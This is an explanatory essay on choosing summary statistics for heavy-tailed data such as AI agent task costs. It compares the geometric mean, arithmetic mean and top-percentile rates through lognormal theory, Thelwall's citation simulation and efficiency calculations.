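# Choosing a summary statistic for heavy-tailed AI evaluation data: geometric mean, arithmetic mean or top-percentile share

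## Heavy-tailed data and the statistics that summarise them

Heavy-tailed data are data in which rare, very large values make up much of the total. Wealth is the classic case. More than a century ago, the economist Vilfredo Pareto found that the richest 20% of the population controlled 80% of the property in Italy, a pattern now known as the 80/20 rule. Nair, Wierman and Zwart contrast wealth with human height in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*. The average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall and few men differ from that by more than 10 inches, but fortunes, city populations and computer file sizes differ by orders of magnitude.

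Some measurements of AI systems are heavy-tailed, with many small values and a few very large ones. An AI agent (a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps) may cost cents to run on most tasks and many dollars on a few. Most harmful incidents involving AI may be minor, and a handful grave. Anyone who compares two systems on such data has to reduce each set of values to a number or two, and the choice of summary statistic can decide which system looks better.

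### Ten task costs

Suppose an agent completes ten tasks, at costs of $0.10, $0.20, $0.30, $0.50, $0.70, $0.90, $1.50, $3, $8 and $60.

The arithmetic mean is the total divided by the number of cases. Here it is $75.20 divided by ten tasks, or $7.52, and eight of the ten tasks cost less than half of that. The median is the middle value when the cases are sorted, or the midpoint of the two middle values when the number of cases is even. Here it is $0.80. The geometric mean of ten numbers is the tenth root of their product, which is easier to compute by averaging the logarithms and exponentiating the result. The natural logarithms of these costs range from −2.30 for the ten-cent task to 4.09 for the $60 task. Their average is 0.141, so the geometric mean is exp(0.141), or about $1.15.

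Now take away the $60 task.

| | All ten tasks | Without the $60 task |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $7.52 | $1.69 |
| Geometric mean | $1.15 | $0.74 |
| Median | $0.80 | $0.70 |
| Largest case's share of the total | 80% | 53% |

One task in ten accounts for most of the arithmetic mean, which falls by more than three quarters without it. The geometric mean falls by only about a third because the logarithm compresses the top of the scale. $60 is 7.5 times $8 but only about 2 units higher on a natural log scale, roughly the distance between $0.10 and $0.70.

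The choice of statistic can change which of two agents appears cheaper. Suppose a second agent completes the same ten tasks for between $2 and $5 each. Its arithmetic mean is at most $5, which is lower than the first agent's, but its geometric mean and median are both at least $2, which is higher than the first agent's.

Adding a standard deviation to the arithmetic mean does not help much. In *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, Limpert and Stahel (2011) collected published results reported as mean plus or minus standard deviation. One study reported insulin in rat blood as 296 ± 172. If the data were normally distributed, about 95% of cases would lie within two standard deviations of the mean, or between −48 and 640, but an insulin concentration cannot be negative. The same calculation for the ten task costs, whose standard deviation is $18.59, gives a range of about −$30 to $45,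 which includes impossible negative costs and excludes the largest cost.

### The lognormal distribution

The simplest model for positive data with a long upper tail is the lognormal distribution, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If Z is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

X = exp(μ + σZ)

is lognormal. The location μ is the mean of the logarithms and the scale σ is their standard deviation. A larger σ means a longer upper tail.

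The usual reason to expect a lognormal distribution is that many small independent influences multiply together. The logarithm of their product is a sum, and a sum of many small independent influences tends towards a normal distribution. In Limpert and Stahel's example, a colony of a million bacteria would instead number two million with one more cell division and half a million with one fewer. Both differ from a million by a factor of two, but the increase in count is twice the decrease.

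Half of all values of Z lie below 0, so the median of X is exp(μ). A sample's geometric mean approaches the same number as the sample grows, because it is the exponential of the average logarithm and the logarithms have mean μ. Vogel (2022), in *The geometric mean?*, traces the sample statistic to Cauchy in 1821 and notes that a theoretical definition for whole populations appeared only in 2013.

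The arithmetic mean of a lognormal distribution is larger:

exp(μ + σ²/2).

The extra term comes from averaging exp(σZ) over the bell curve. The normal density contributes a factor exp(−z²/2), so the combined exponent is σz − z²/2, which equals σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2. The constant σ²/2 gives a factor exp(σ²/2), which comes out of the integral. The rest is a bell curve centred on σ instead of 0 and integrates to 1, so the average is exp(σ²/2).

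For task costs, the original curve, centred on 0, shows how the tasks are distributed, and the shifted curve, centred on σ, shows how the spending is distributed across them. When σ is 2, the typical dollar goes to a task two standard deviations above the median. The largest cases' share of the total is the area under the shifted curve above z, the point at which the top group begins (2.33 for the top 1%, 1.28 for the top 10%). This area equals Φ(σ − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

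| σ | Arithmetic mean ÷ median | Cases below the arithmetic mean | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 60% | 3% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 69% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 84% | 37% |
| 3 | 90 | 93% | 75% |

So "the average" is nearly unambiguous at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 3 it is close to meaningless unless the writer specifies which one. For the ten task costs, μ is about 0.14 and σ about 1.9. With these values, the formulas give an arithmetic mean of $6.89 (actual $7.52) and a top-tenth share of 73% (actual 80%). The match is decent, but ten values are far too few to establish that costs are lognormal.

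### The Pareto tail

A Pareto tail falls off more slowly. Above some minimum value, the chance that a case exceeds x is proportional to x to the power −α, where α is the tail index. With α = 1, every doubling of x halves the number of cases that exceed it, and this goes on for as far as the tail extends. In a lognormal distribution each further doubling removes a larger fraction of the remaining cases than the one before. A smaller α means a heavier tail. (Some authors use α for the exponent of the density curve, which is larger by one. The figures below are all tail indices.)

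A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean and variance, however large its σ. A Pareto tail has an infinite variance if α is 2 or less, and an infinite mean as well if α is 1 or less. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the standard explanation of how a mean can be infinite when every actual sample has a finite average. If researchers drew many samples from such a distribution, most of the averages would be modest but a few would be enormous, so no single average would reliably predict the next. The averages also tend to rise with sample size, because larger samples are likely to include more extreme values. At α = 0.8, a sample of 10,000 cases typically has an average about three times that of a sample of 100.

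The same work includes an example of this kind, a set of 119 wars fought between 1816 and 1980, ranked by battle deaths relative to the combined populations of the countries involved. The estimated tail index is 0.80. The true mean is finite, because the number of deaths cannot exceed the number of people. The index describes how averages behave well below that limit, where the data lie.

When α is greater than 1 and the whole distribution is Pareto, the top fraction P of cases holds a share P^(1 − 1/α) of the total. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) derives that α must be about 1.16 for the 80/20 rule to hold exactly. The top 1% then hold 53% of the total, compared with 10% at α = 2. The median and the geometric mean are finite for every α, but they differ in a Pareto distribution. At α = 1, the median is 2 times the minimum value and the geometric mean is 2.72 times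 the minimum. The geometric mean estimates the median for the lognormal and other distributions whose logarithms are symmetric.

Few real quantities follow a Pareto distribution across their whole range, so people speak of a Pareto tail. A dataset can look lognormal for most of its values and Pareto for the largest ones.

Nair and colleagues warn that five people from different fields are likely to define "heavy-tailed" in five different ways. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of any exponential distribution, in which each equal step up in x removes the same fraction of the remaining cases. Pareto and lognormal distributions both qualify, including a lognormal with σ = 0.1, whose top 1% holds only 1.3% of the total and which needs no special statistics. The choice of summary depends instead on how much of the total the rare large values make up, which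 is the looser sense given at the start of this section.

A concentrated total does not prove that a distribution has a heavy tail in the formal sense. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (Hippeläinen, 2026) constructs an 80/20 split from only two values. In cost terms, if two of ten tasks cost $4 each and the other eight cost $0.25 each, the top 20% of tasks account for exactly 80% of the spending, even though the distribution has no tail.

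### Two meanings of "top-percentile share"

The phrase can refer to two different statistics, and the difference matters in everything that follows.

The top-X% rate is the fraction of a group's cases that lie above the cut-off for the top X% of cases pooled from all the groups under comparison. Research evaluators use it to compare countries by the percentage of their articles among the world's most cited 1%. If a group is no different from the rest of the pool, its rate should be near X%.

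The other is the top-X% share, the fraction of the total that the largest X% of cases account for. It is familiar from income and wealth statistics, such as the claim, quoted by Nair and colleagues, that the top 1% of the population controls 35% of the wealth.

The two agents from earlier show how much the top-10% rate and the top-10% share can differ. They have twenty task costs between them, so the top 10% of the pool is the two largest, $60 and $8, both from the first agent. The first agent's top-10% rate is therefore 2 out of 10, or 20%, and the second agent's is zero. The first agent's top-10% share of its own total is 80%. If the $60 task had cost $600, the rate would still be 20%, because it depends only on how many tasks pass the cut-off, but the share would rise to 98%.

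The share and the rate also respond differently to changes in cost. If every task of one agent became ten times more expensive, its top-X% share of the total would not change, because the numerator and denominator would grow together. Its rate would usually rise, because more of its tasks would exceed the pooled cut-off. A share of the total describes how unequal one system's costs are, so it cannot show on its own which of two systems costs less.

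### Estimand, bias and precision

Three questions about a summary statistic are easy to run together.

The estimand is the quantity an evaluator wants the statistic to estimate. Someone budgeting for a thousand more tasks needs the arithmetic mean cost across all the tasks the agent might face, because a thousand times that mean is the expected bill. Someone who wants to know what an ordinary task costs needs the median. Collecting more data does not remove the difference between the two, and statistical theory does not determine which one a reader needs.

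A statistic is biased if its average over many repeated samples differs from the estimand, so the same statistic can be biased for one estimand and nearly unbiased for another. The arithmetic mean of a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the population's arithmetic mean whenever that is finite. For lognormal data, the geometric mean slightly overestimates the median on average. Its average over repeated samples of n cases is exp(μ + σ²/(2n)), which is about 20% too high for ten cases with σ = 1.9 and 0.2% too high for a thousand. The geometric mean is a poor estimate of the arithmetic mean, however large the sample. With σ = 2, it converges to about a seventh of the correct value as the sample grows.

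Precision is how little a statistic varies from sample to sample, relative to the difference it has to detect. Measuring variation relative to that difference is necessary because a statistic that equalled 5 for every dataset would never vary, but could not tell two systems apart. It also lets us fairly compare the precision of an average in dollars with that of a rate in per cent, which have no common unit.

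Thelwall (2015), in *The precision of the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and percentiles*, compared the precision of these statistics on simulated citation counts. The geometric mean separated two lognormal groups most reliably and the top-1% rate least reliably. Thelwall gave every group the same σ, so the group with the larger μ is ahead on both means, the median and every top-X% rate, and the statistics can differ only in how reliably they detect that order. The two agents above have very different spreads, and their order depends on the statistic.

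## The simulation that compared the statistics on lognormal data

Thelwall's simulation addressed a dispute in research evaluation, where governments and universities compare countries or departments by how often other researchers cite their articles. The usual statistic is the arithmetic mean, taken after dividing each article's citations by the average for its field and year. A single article can distort this mean. In the 2011/2012 Leiden Ranking of 500 universities, the University of Göttingen came 2nd by mean citations and 238th by its top-10% rate. Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues (2012), in *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012*, attributed the gap to one extremely highly cited publication. They added the top-10% rate to the ranking because such a publication barely affects it.

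Other researchers wanted to drop averages. *Turning the tables in citation analysis one more time (2011)* proposed indicators based on percentile ranks, on the grounds that skewed citation counts "should not be arithmetically averaged". Bornmann (2011) reproduces an exchange on this point in *skewed citation distributions should not be averaged*, a message to a mailing list for citation researchers. In it, Wolfgang Glänzel defends the mean using the central limit theorem, under which the averages of large random samples roughly follow a normal distribution even if the individual values do not, provided the variance is finite. Loet Leydesdorff replied that evaluators rarely have samples that large.

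Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Mutz (2012), in *The use of percentiles and percentile rank classes*, add that percentiles require no assumption about the shape of the distribution and have a natural benchmark, the expected rate of X%. They also note that ties can make an exact cut-off impossible. In their example of 41 articles, two have 15 citations and four have 14, so no cut-off selects exactly the top 10%.

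A top-X% rate also ignores differences among results below the cutoff. Bornmann and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Percentile Measures of Citation Impact*, imagine one researcher whose papers rank between the top 11% and the top 91% of their field, and another whose papers all rank between the top 71% and the top 91%. The first has done better, but both have a top-10% rate of zero.

The geometric mean uses every value but still resists outliers, as it did with the ten task costs. Thelwall set out to find which statistic is best at telling two groups apart, which these properties alone don't establish.

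### Two countries and the rest of the world

Each repetition of the simulation generates one year's articles in one field. It draws citation counts for two countries and the rest of the world from three lognormal distributions, all with σ = 1. Citations are whole numbers, so Thelwall used a discretised lognormal distribution, in which the probability of a value x is the area under the lognormal curve between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The smallest possible value is 1, so each draw represents an article's citations plus one.

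Three things vary independently:

- The two countries' μ runs from 0.90 to 1.10 in steps of 0.02, which gives 55 pairs of unequal values.
- Each country publishes 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the world's articles, which gives 25 combinations.
- The field contains 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 50,000 articles in total.

That makes 6,875 settings, or 1,375 for each field size, and Thelwall ran each one 1,000 times. The rest of the world's μ adjusts in each setting to keep the overall arithmetic mean constant.

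Thelwall kept the differences between the countries small because every statistic would detect much larger ones. A gap of 0.20 in μ makes one country's median about 22% higher than the other's, and a gap of 0.02 makes it about 2% higher. The country samples are also much smaller than the field totals, ranging from 25 articles in the smallest fields to 12,500 in the largest.

### When two countries count as separated

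For every repetition, Thelwall calculated each country's arithmetic mean, geometric mean, and top-1%, top-10% and top-50% rates. Articles tied at a cut-off each counted as a fraction of an article. For each country, a statistic's 95% interval ran from the 25th smallest to the 25th largest of its 1,000 values.

To compare the two countries, Thelwall took the upper half of the interval for the country with the lower mean and the lower half of the interval for the other. He averaged the widths of these halves and divided the result by the gap between the countries' mean values of the statistic. A ratio below 1 counts as separation.

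Suppose each country publishes 500 articles in a field of 5,000. If we ignore the rounding to whole numbers, the average logarithm has a standard error of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so its 95% interval is about ±0.088. If μ is 0.90 for one country and 1.00 for another, the criterion is 0.088/0.10 = 0.88, and the geometric mean separates them. If the second country's μ is 0.98 instead, the criterion rises to 0.088/0.08 = 1.10, and the geometric mean no longer separates them.

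This is a lenient standard. At a value of 1, each country's mean lies on the edge of the other's interval, and the intervals stop overlapping only below 0.5. For two equally precise, roughly normal estimates, a value of 1 means that one year's data would rank the countries correctly about 92% of the time, but a conventional 5% significance test would detect the difference only about 28% of the time. So "separated" does not mean that a real comparison would usually reach statistical significance. The threshold is the same for all five statistics, so it doesn't obviously favour any of them.

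Thelwall rejected the more familiar design of running a significance test on the simulated data and counting how often it detected the difference, because the standard tests are unsuitable for top-X% rates. The t-test does not suit data in which most values are zero, as they often are for a small country's top-1% rate. Rank-based tests can give a significant result just because two countries differ in size. Thelwall demonstrated this with two countries that had the same μ but published 75 and 25 articles in a field of 500. Over 1,000 repetitions, their average top-1% rates were almost identical, at 0.79% and 0.76%, but the larger country had no top-1% articles in 53.5% of repetitions and the smaller country had none in 80.5%. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of values by their ranks, therefore gave a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

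### How often each statistic succeeded

The table gives the number of settings, out of 1,375 for each field size, in which each statistic separated the two countries.

| Articles in the field | Geometric mean | Top-50% rate | Arithmetic mean | Top-10% rate | Top-1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 58 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 609 | 533 | 429 | 306 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 819 | 870 (probably 770) | 668 | 545 | 71 |
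| 50,000 | 1,158 | 1,139 | 1,087 | 1,018 | 563 |

With 5,000 articles, the geometric mean succeeded in 44% of settings, the top-50% rate in 39%, the arithmetic mean in 31%, the top-10% rate in 22% and the top-1% rate in less than 1%. With 50,000 articles, the first four were closer together, at 84%, 83%, 79% and 74%, because most of the differences were easy to detect. The top-1% rate reached only 41%, which was still below the geometric mean's result with 5,000 articles.

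The arithmetic mean also beat the top-10% rate at every field size where either succeeded. This weakens the argument that evaluators should replace averages with top-10% rates because averages are unstable. The top-10% rate does protect a ranking from a single outlier like Göttingen's article, but it is noisier than the arithmetic mean on ordinary lognormal data with equal σ.

The percentages depend on the gaps in μ that Thelwall chose, as the paper acknowledges. Wider gaps would have raised every percentage, so the ranking of the statistics is more informative than the percentages themselves.

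The simulation results support a lower requirement for each country than the paper's guideline. Thelwall suggests that 50,000 articles would be enough to tell countries apart unless the differences were very small, and notes that 13 countries published at least that many in 2014. But 50,000 is the size of the whole simulated field, in which each country published between 2,500 and 12,500 articles.

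The paper contains several errors. For example, the original table gives the top-50% rate at 10,000 articles as "870 (56%)", but 870 out of 1,375 is 63%. A count of 770 would match the percentage and keep the top-50% rate behind the geometric mean, as it is at every other size and as the paper concludes.

The paper contains a few errors, but they don't change the ranking. Its abstract and that of the version Thelwall published in the *Journal of Informetrics* in 2016 both give the number of simulated citation counts as 97 trillion. The paper's own multiplication gives about 91 billion (91,437,500,000), roughly a thousandth as many. One passage and one caption also reverse the meaning of the criterion, but the formula shows that low values mean separation.

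### How well the interval formulas did

A real country has one set of articles, not 1,000 repetitions, so evaluators need a formula for the uncertainty. For the geometric mean, the standard method calculates the average logarithm plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and exponentiates the two limits. For a top-X% rate p based on n articles, the standard formula is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Thelwall compared the limits from these formulas with the simulated ones, expressing each discrepancy as a percentage of the simulated interval's width. For the geometric mean, the average discrepancy was 0% or 1%, and the largest was 10%. (The text says 7%, but the paper's table goes up to 10%.)

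The formula for top-X% rates did much worse. In fields of 5,000 articles or more, it made the limits 4% to 12% too wide on average, which makes real differences harder to detect. Individual limits were far less accurate. In fields of 500 articles, limits for the top-1% rate ranged from 65% too narrow to 132% too wide.

Thelwall suggests small samples and tied ranks as possible causes. Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because even with 50,000 articles some limits were about 30% too narrow and others as much as 100% too wide.

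Thelwall did not test a formula for the arithmetic mean because no exact one exists for lognormal data. *The Accuracy of Confidence Intervals for Field Normalised Indicators (2017)*, a later paper on combining fields, found that at least one method always gave reasonably accurate confidence intervals for an indicator based on logarithms. This was not always true for the equivalent indicator based on raw citation counts.

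### What the simulation assumes

The most important assumption is that σ is equal. Thelwall doubts this holds in practice, citing research by Albarrán, Perianes-Rodríguez and Ruiz-Castillo in which countries differed mainly in their percentages of very highly cited articles. Where σ differs, Thelwall regards the choice between the statistics as partly conceptual.

The simulation also treats every article as an independent draw. In a small country, a few research groups may write most of the articles in a field, and each group's articles may attract similar numbers of citations, so 500 articles may contain less information than 500 independent draws. Thelwall adds that a country with one excellent group could legitimately excel only on the top-1% rate.

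Each comparison also covers only a single field and year. Dividing by field averages lets evaluators combine fields, and Thelwall expects the same ranking if every field has the same σ and one country has the same advantage in all of them, which he considers rare. When the fields differ, the combined data need not be lognormal, and he offers no general recommendation.

### Whether citation counts are lognormal

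The lognormal is still a common model for citation counts. *An FWCI decomposition of Science Foundation Ireland funding (2026)*, for example, assumes that counts within a field are approximately lognormal and cites an earlier claim that σ² is about 1.3 in every field. Thelwall's own later work casts doubt on both ideas.

The main alternative to the lognormal is the hooked power law, in which the probability of n citations is proportional to (B + n) raised to a negative power. The constant B flattens the curve for small counts, while the largest counts follow a Pareto tail. *The Discretised Lognormal and Hooked Power Law Distributions for Complete Citation Data (2016)* compared the two models in 26 fields over seven years. The hooked power law fitted better in two thirds of the cases at least three years old and in nearly all the newer ones, although the differences were mostly small.

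Thelwall (2016), in *Are the discretised lognormal and hooked power law distributions plausible*, then tested whether either model could have produced the data. Using nearly 136,000 articles from 23 fields, he found the lognormal plausible in only 4 fields and the hooked power law in 5. Every field had more uncited articles than the fitted lognormal predicted. The test is demanding with large samples because they reveal even trivial mismatches. With 500 articles from each field, the lognormal was plausible in 14 fields.

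The fitted σ ranged from 1.05 to 1.82 across fields, which is strong evidence against a universal value. All the fitted values were above the σ of 1 that Thelwall had simulated. A larger σ should increase the geometric mean's advantage over the arithmetic mean, because the arithmetic mean depends more on the largest values.

The hooked power law would be a more serious problem for the arithmetic mean if it implied an infinite variance. The fitted tail index was below 2, which implies infinite variance, in five of the 23 fields, but the lognormal fitted better in all five. In the 17 fields where the hooked power law fitted better, the tail index was between 2.1 and 13.7, so the variance was finite.

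Some of the misfit may come from mixing specialisms. Thelwall (2016), in *Citation count distributions for large monodisciplinary journals*, fitted both models to 50 large journals, which tend to cover narrower subjects than whole fields. The lognormal fitted significantly better in 36 journals and the hooked power law in none, although small, systematic errors remained. Apart from two defence magazines, σ ranged from 0.73 to 1.16, close to the simulated value.

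So the lognormal approximates a narrow subject reasonably well and a broad field less well. Thelwall says his precision result rests on limiting assumptions. The original simulation used only the lognormal, and he suggests testing citation indicators under both models and trusting the properties that hold in both.

### The same comparison on real citations

*More Precise Methods for National Research Citation Impact Comparisons* (Fairclough and Thelwall, 2015), which predates the simulation, avoids some of these assumptions. It used real citations from 26 fields between 2009 and 2015 to compare nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. It divided credit for an international article by each country's share of its authors.

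Precision was measured as the range of values across countries divided by the typical width of a 95% interval. With Russia and the incomplete year 2015 left out, the geometric mean ranged from about 0.8 to 1.4 times the world figure, a range of 0.6, and the typical interval was 0.22 wide, for a ratio of 2.7. The paper also gives the width as 0.016, which does not fit its calculation. The top-10% rate ranged from 6% to 15%, with intervals about 7 percentage points wide, for a ratio of 1.3.

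By this measure the geometric mean was about twice as precise as the top-10% rate. Fairclough and Thelwall also resampled the articles 999 times to estimate intervals for both means, and the arithmetic mean was substantially less precise. The agreement with the simulation is reassuring because the real countries could have different values of σ, and resampling does not require lognormal data. The study did not include the top-1% or top-50% rate, so it checks only part of the ranking.

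Even the geometric mean was too imprecise for most practical purposes. The intervals were too wide to distinguish most pairs of countries within a field, although the median field had more than 5,000 articles in every year before 2015.

### When the difference is in the upper tail

The top-1% rate can still be useful when the differences are large. Rodríguez-Navarro (2026), in *Improving disruptive research in the EU*, argues that technological breakthroughs depend on a tiny number of very highly cited papers, which evaluators can miss if they look at the bulk of the distribution. His main example is graphene research. Between 2016 and 2020, 9,049 graphene papers had only EU authors and 5,802 had only US authors, but just 27 of the EU papers were among the world's most cited 1%, compared with 125 of the US papers.

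The top-1% rates are therefore 0.3% and 2.2%. If the papers were independent, the difference would be about nine standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. If both sets of citations were lognormal with σ = 1, μ would have to differ by about 0.73 to produce these rates, more than three times the largest difference Thelwall simulated. A larger σ for the United States could produce the same rates with a smaller difference in μ, and the top-1% rates alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

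## Why the geometric mean is most precise, and when the order changes

The order Thelwall found by simulation also follows from a short calculation, which assumes continuous lognormal data with the same σ in both groups. The calculation gives the ranking at any σ, while the simulation used only σ = 1.

### Putting the statistics on one scale

We can compare the statistics on a common scale by converting a difference in any of them to the shift in μ it implies. Suppose two agents both have a σ of 1. If the second agent's arithmetic mean is 10.5% higher than the first's, its μ must be higher by 0.1, because exp(0.1) is 1.105. The shift is also 0.1 if 10% of the first agent's tasks and 11.9% of the second's cost more than some fixed amount.

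So we can compare statistics by how much the implied shift varies from sample to sample. If a statistic has sampling variance V and changes by m for each unit of change in μ, the implied shift has variance V/m². For the geometric mean of n cases, this variance is σ²/n, because the logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. We can then divide another statistic's V/m² by σ²/n. A ratio of 3 means that the other statistic needs three times as many cases to be as precise as the geometric mean.

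Statisticians call this ratio Pitman's asymptotic relative efficiency. *Adjusting for non-confounding covariates in case-control association studies* (2022) restates the definition, which uses differences that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. If the difference were fixed, any sensible test would detect it with a large enough sample, so the comparison could not distinguish between the tests.

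### The formulas

For the arithmetic mean, we need the variance of lognormal data. *A Deep Probabilistic Model for Customer Lifetime Value Prediction* (2019), which deals with heavy-tailed customer spending, gives the variance of the mean of n cases as

(exp(σ²) − 1) exp(2μ + σ²)/n.

The factor exp(2μ + σ²) is the square of the true mean. A small shift in μ changes the mean by the shift times the mean itself, so m² is also the square of the mean and cancels this factor. The implied shift has variance (exp(σ²) − 1)/n, and the ratio is

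(exp(σ²) − 1)/σ².

For a top-X% rate, let p = X/100 be the fraction of cases above the cut-off, which lies z standard deviations above μ on the log scale. Each case is either above the cut-off or not, so the rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. If μ rises by a small amount δ, the bell curve moves to the right by δ/σ standard deviations. A slice of that width, with height φ(z), crosses the cut-off, where φ is the normal density. The rate therefore rises by φ(z)δ/σ, and the ratio is

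p(1 − p)/φ(z)².

The table gives the results at σ = 1. The last column gives the fraction of the information about μ that each statistic keeps, calculated as one divided by the ratio.

| Statistic | Variance relative to the geometric mean | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1 | 100% |
| Top-50% rate | 1.57 | 64% |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.72 | 58% |
| Top-10% rate | 2.92 | 34% |
| Top-1% rate | 13.9 | 7% |

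The simulation produced this order. The top-50% rate loses 36% of the information, the smallest loss of any cut-off. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (Kyomuhangi, Abeku and colleagues, 2020) cites the same minimum for health measurements that researchers convert into "positive" and "negative". It also shows that the loss is greatest when nearly everyone falls on the same side of the cut-off, as with a top-1% rate.

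A statistic with a narrower confidence interval can still be less precise, because it may also respond less to a change in μ. Fairclough and Thelwall point out that a confidence interval for a top-1% rate would be only about a third as wide as one for a top-10% rate. But the bell curve's height is 0.027 at the top-1% cut-off and 0.176 at the top-10% cut-off, so the same shift in μ changes the top-1% rate only about 15% as much as the top-10% rate.

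Medical researchers face the same problem when they divide patients into "responders" and "non-responders". *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) describes a study of 21,435 randomised trials that Erik did with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. Trials with a yes-or-no outcome had larger samples on average than trials with a numerical outcome, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The two sets of trials studied different things, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a cut-off, but the result is what we would expect from the formula.

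### Checking the formulas against the simulation

The formulas need one adjustment to predict the simulation's counts, because Thelwall took each cut-off from all the articles in the field, including the country's own. When a country happens to have a good year, its articles raise the cut-off, which partly cancels the gain. This multiplies the variance of the country's rate by roughly 1 − w, where w is the country's share of the field.

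For fields of 5,000 articles, the adjusted formulas predict that the geometric mean will separate the countries in 631 of the 1,375 settings (609 in the simulation), the top-50% rate in 502 (533), the arithmetic mean in 432 (429), the top-10% rate in 299 (306) and the top-1% rate in 5 (6). For fields of 10,000 articles, the formulas predict 747 for the top-50% rate, which supports reading the suspicious count of 870 as a misprint for 770.

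The standard interval formula for top-X% rates is inaccurate partly because it omits this adjustment. Its intervals are about 3% too wide for a country with 5% of the articles and 15% too wide for one with 25%. The adjustment does not make the rates any better for comparing two countries directly. Both countries have the same cut-off, so changes in it largely cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, and the ratios in the table apply.

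### How the order depends on σ

Only the arithmetic mean's precision relative to the geometric mean depends on σ, because the arithmetic mean's variance grows with exp(σ²). A top-X% rate is the same whether we count costs above a cut-off or log costs above the log of the cut-off, and stretching the log scale changes the rate's precision and the geometric mean's in the same proportion.

The geometric mean is the most precise throughout, but when σ is small the arithmetic mean is almost as precise, with a ratio close to 1 + σ²/2. At σ = 0.5 its ratio is 1.14, and it ranks second. It falls behind the top-50% rate at a σ of about 0.92, the top-10% rate at about 1.36 and the top-1% rate at about 2.01. The arithmetic mean's ratio reaches about 42 at σ = 2.33, a value from data on AI task costs that a later section examines.

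Thelwall's choice of σ = 1 is therefore close to the point where the arithmetic mean and the top-50% rate change order. At σ = 0.9, the arithmetic mean would have been level with the top-50% rate or slightly ahead. The boundary at σ = 1.36 matters more, because the σ fitted to real citation fields ranged from 1.05 to 1.82. The arithmetic mean beat the top-10% rate in the simulation, but it would not do so in fields at the upper end of that range.

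The shifted bell curve explains why the arithmetic mean loses precision so quickly as σ grows. The curve for spending is centred σ standard deviations above the median, but variance depends on squared costs, whose curve is centred at 2σ. At σ = 1, half of the average squared cost comes from tasks more than 2 standard deviations above the median, about one task in 44. At σ = 2.33, half comes from tasks more than 4.66 standard deviations above the median, about one in 630,000.

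Limpert and Stahel ran simulations that provide an independent check on the formula. They compared two lognormal groups using a t-test on the logarithms and another on the raw values, and looked for the sample size at which the second test matched the power of the first. When the test on logarithms needed 10 cases per group, the test on raw values needed 16 at a σ of about 0.88 and 22 at about 1.13. The formula gives 15 and 20. When the test on logarithms used 50 cases per group at the larger σ, the test on raw values needed 80% more, compared with 103% more from the formula. Exact agreement would be surprising, because the formula is for small differences and large samples, and a difference must be large to be detected with 10 cases per group.

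*Analyzing lognormal data* (Motulsky, Head and Clarke, 2025) shows how this loss of precision can hide a difference in a single experiment. It compares simulated drug-potency values from two lognormal distributions with medians of 100 and 400 and a σ of about 1.39. A t-test on the raw values gave a p-value of 0.22, which is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. The same test on the logarithms gave 0.015. At this σ, the arithmetic mean needs about three times as many cases as the geometric mean for the same relative precision.

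They also warn against deleting outliers to make the arithmetic mean usable. They drew 20 samples of 100 values from a lognormal distribution with σ of only about 0.4, and a standard outlier test flagged the largest value in 12 of them. A lognormal distribution routinely produces such values, so there was nothing wrong with them.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ in μ with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If one case's contribution to the implied shift has variance v, each group needs about

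n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² v/δ²

cases. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For the geometric mean v is σ², and for the other statistics it is σ² times the ratio.

The next table uses δ = 0.2, which makes every cost about 22% higher.

| Cases needed per group | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 100 | 390 | 2,100 |
| Top-50% rate | 150 | 620 | 3,300 |
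| Arithmetic mean | 110 | 670 | 89,000 |
| Top-10% rate | 290 | 1,100 | 6,200 |
| Top-1% rate | 1,400 | 5,500 | 30,000 |

At σ = 2.33, even the geometric mean needs thousands of tasks to detect a 22% difference, and the arithmetic mean needs three times as many as the top-1% rate. If one agent's costs are instead double the other's, every task count in the table falls by a factor of 12. At σ = 2.33, the geometric mean then needs about 180 tasks per agent, the top-1% rate 2,500 and the arithmetic mean 7,400.

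These are large-sample calculations, not simulation results. They assume that each statistic follows a bell curve across samples, which is a good approximation for the average logarithm but a poor one for the arithmetic mean at high σ. *Can the Immune System Perform a t-Test?* illustrates this problem with lognormal data. The heavy tail means the average approaches a bell curve only slowly as the sample grows, and the t-test can fail badly at smaller sample sizes.

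Convergence is slower when σ is larger. *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables* shows that the variance of the logarithm of a sum of n lognormal values approaches C²/n only when n is large. C² is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, or exp(σ²) − 1, which is 1.7 at σ = 1 and 227 at σ = 2.33. At σ = 2.33, a few hundred tasks are far too few for the variance to be close to C²/n.

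A sample of 89,000 tasks is not enough either, because its average is still too skewed. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and it is 0 for a bell curve and 2 for an exponential distribution. The average of 670 cases at σ = 1 has a skewness of about 0.24, which is harmless, but the average of 89,000 cases at σ = 2.33 has a skewness of about 12.

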